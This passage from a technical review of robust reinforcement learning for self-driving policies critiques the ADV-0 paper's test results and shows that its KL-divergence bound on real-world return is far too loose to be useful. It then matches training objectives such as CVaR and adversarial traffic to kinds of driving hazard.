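ADV-0's policies did best on every measure in the table. In replayed traffic, however, the minimum time to collision was slightly longer for policies trained on scripted attacks (1.60 seconds) than for ADV-0's (1.53 seconds). The near-miss rate excludes crashes, so a policy could lower its rate by hitting the other car. This is unlikely to explain ADV-0's results, because its policies also had longer times to collision and less need for hard braking in reactive traffic. The results for these scenes don't include crash rates or route completion, so slower driving could account for some of the improvement. In the generated tests, though, ADV-0's policies also completed more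 of their routes than the others.

The small number of scenes is a bigger weakness. Each category contains only about 16 to 37 scenes, and the published error margins reflect variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from testing on so few scenes. If a policy had near misses in 13 of 17 scenes, the exact 95% interval for its near-miss rate would run from 50% to 93%. All the policies drove the same scenes, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the individual rates.

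Another limit of the test is that its recordings contain no crashes. In each close call, somebody reacted in time or got lucky, so these scenes may be easier than ones that end in collisions. A policy that drives differently from the recorded driver may never reach the critical moment, and replayed cars will not respond to what it does. Reactive cars respond, but their rules make them more attentive than a driver looking at a phone. The results are good evidence that ADV-0's policies leave more room in conflicts that its adversary did not create, but they cannot provide a crash rate for real roads or cover hazards missing from the recordings.

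### ADV-0's bound on real-world return

The ADV-0 paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. If $D$ is the adversary's average KL divergence from the traffic model, it states that

$$J_{\text{real}}\;\ge\;J_{\text{adv}}-\frac{\gamma V_{\max}\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{D}$$

where $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{adv}}$ are the policy's expected returns in real traffic and against the adversary, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest value any traffic state can have.

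The proof assumes that the traffic model is an accurate copy of real traffic. If that were true, a designer could sample traffic from the model and measure the policy's return directly, without a bound. The paper says that real traffic can be any distribution near the model, including the rare events that matter most, and calls this a strong assumption. But the proof does not account for the distance between real traffic and the model. Doing so would require subtracting a second term of the same form, with $D$ replaced by the KL divergence of real traffic from the model.

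Traffic made up entirely of rare events is also far from the model. If the model gives those events a total probability of $p$, the KL divergence is at least $\log(1/p)$, which is 6.9 nats when $p = 0.001$.

Even if the assumption holds, the bound is far too loose to use. With $\gamma=0.99$, $V_{\max}=50$ and $D=0.1$, the subtracted term is

$$\frac{0.99\times50\times\sqrt2}{0.01}\times\sqrt{0.1}\approx2{,}200$$

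ADV-0's policies average returns of about 46, so the guarantee is only that their real return is at least about −2,150, which is far below the score of about −10 for a car that drives straight off the road.

The bound is even looser with the paper's own values. The paper defines $V_{\max}$ as the largest one-step reward divided by $1-\gamma$. Reaching the destination earns 10 points, so $V_{\max}$ is at least 1,000 and the subtracted term is at least 44,000. The paper also lists a "KL drift" of 0.27 after two million training steps, without defining it. If this is the right value for $D$, the term is about 73,000. Even with $V_{\max}=50$, $D$ would have to be below about 0.00004 for the bound to guarantee a positive return.

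A companion bound on safety violations has the same problem. With $D=0.1$ and a cost of 1 per violation, it adds about 4,400 to the expected cost measured against the adversary. In these simulations, a drive ends at its first violation, so its cost can be at most 1.

The bound is loose largely because it treats the drive as endless and lets the traffic distribution differ at every step. ADV-0's adversary instead picks one path before a nine-second drive begins. For a single choice, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probabilities the adversary and the traffic model assign to any set of paths differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. The average return can therefore differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ times the range of possible returns. With $D=0.1$ and a range of 100 points, the difference is at most about 22, so an average return of 46 against the adversary would guarantee at least about 24 in traffic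 that matches the model.

That guarantee is meaningful for average return, but not for rare hazards. Applied to crashes, the same argument limits the difference in crash rates only to 22 percentage points, so a policy could meet the guarantee and still crash thousands of times more often than a human driver.

### Matching objectives to hazards

The table gives the most suitable objective for each of the five kinds of hazard, along with the strongest available support.

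| Hazard | Most suitable objective | Strongest support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour at an unlucky moment | CVaR or another tail-risk objective | Experiment, in simulation |
| Behaviour that the model underestimates | CVaR, or CVaR over a set of models when data are scarce | Proof, for an exact solution |
| Behaviour absent from the data | Wasserstein set, or minimax over a list that includes the behaviour | Proof, if the designer's set includes it |
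| No opposing driver | Adversary or uncertainty set that changes the scene | Argument only |
| Deliberate obstruction | Adversary that gains from delay and loses in a crash | Argument only |

The model's probabilities for ordinary behaviour may be roughly right, but a plain average gives little weight to crashes. Stachowicz and Levine make this argument for rollovers, and their CVaR-trained car had fewer of them, though it drove without other traffic. The best evidence in traffic comes from Greenberg and colleagues' car-following game and Li and colleagues' junction tests, but the hazards in both were fairly common, so neither study tested truly rare ones. Restrained minimax training also has experimental support here, since ADV-0 reduced crashes in replayed traffic, but nobody has shown which approach works better.

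CVaR's guarantee for underestimated behaviour follows from its equivalence to an adversary with a limited budget. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this equivalence to justify CVaR as protection against modelling errors. The guarantee requires an accurate calculation of the policy's CVaR, which a neural network trained from samples may not provide. An uncertainty set based on KL divergence has a similar guarantee for every distribution inside it.

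For behaviour absent from the data, the proof holds almost by definition, because a policy that withstands the worst member of a set withstands every other member. The proof covers a hazard only if the designer's set contains it. The experiments are encouraging, but they tested planners. Ham and Ahn's planner, for example, avoided most collisions with a type of obstacle missing from its training data. A comparable test of trained driving policies would be the most useful part of the experiment described above.

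An adversary that only moves cars cannot create floods or closed lanes. Wei and colleagues instead falsify the ego vehicle's observations, which is closer to a perception failure. But their policy observes only its own motion and the six nearest vehicles, so no training objective could teach it to stop for water or cones. It would need sensors and inputs that can detect these hazards before the choice of objective could matter.

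No one has yet trained a driving policy against an adversary whose goals match those of a person who blocks a car for fun. The adversary of Wei and colleagues plays a general-sum game, but it is rewarded for collisions, which such a person wants to avoid. The one that Ma and colleagues built in 2018 limits its attacks but has no safety of its own to protect. A zero-sum adversary that tries to reduce the policy's whole reward still gives the policy practice with delay, so it is a reasonable substitute as long as the test counts stalls as well as crashes.
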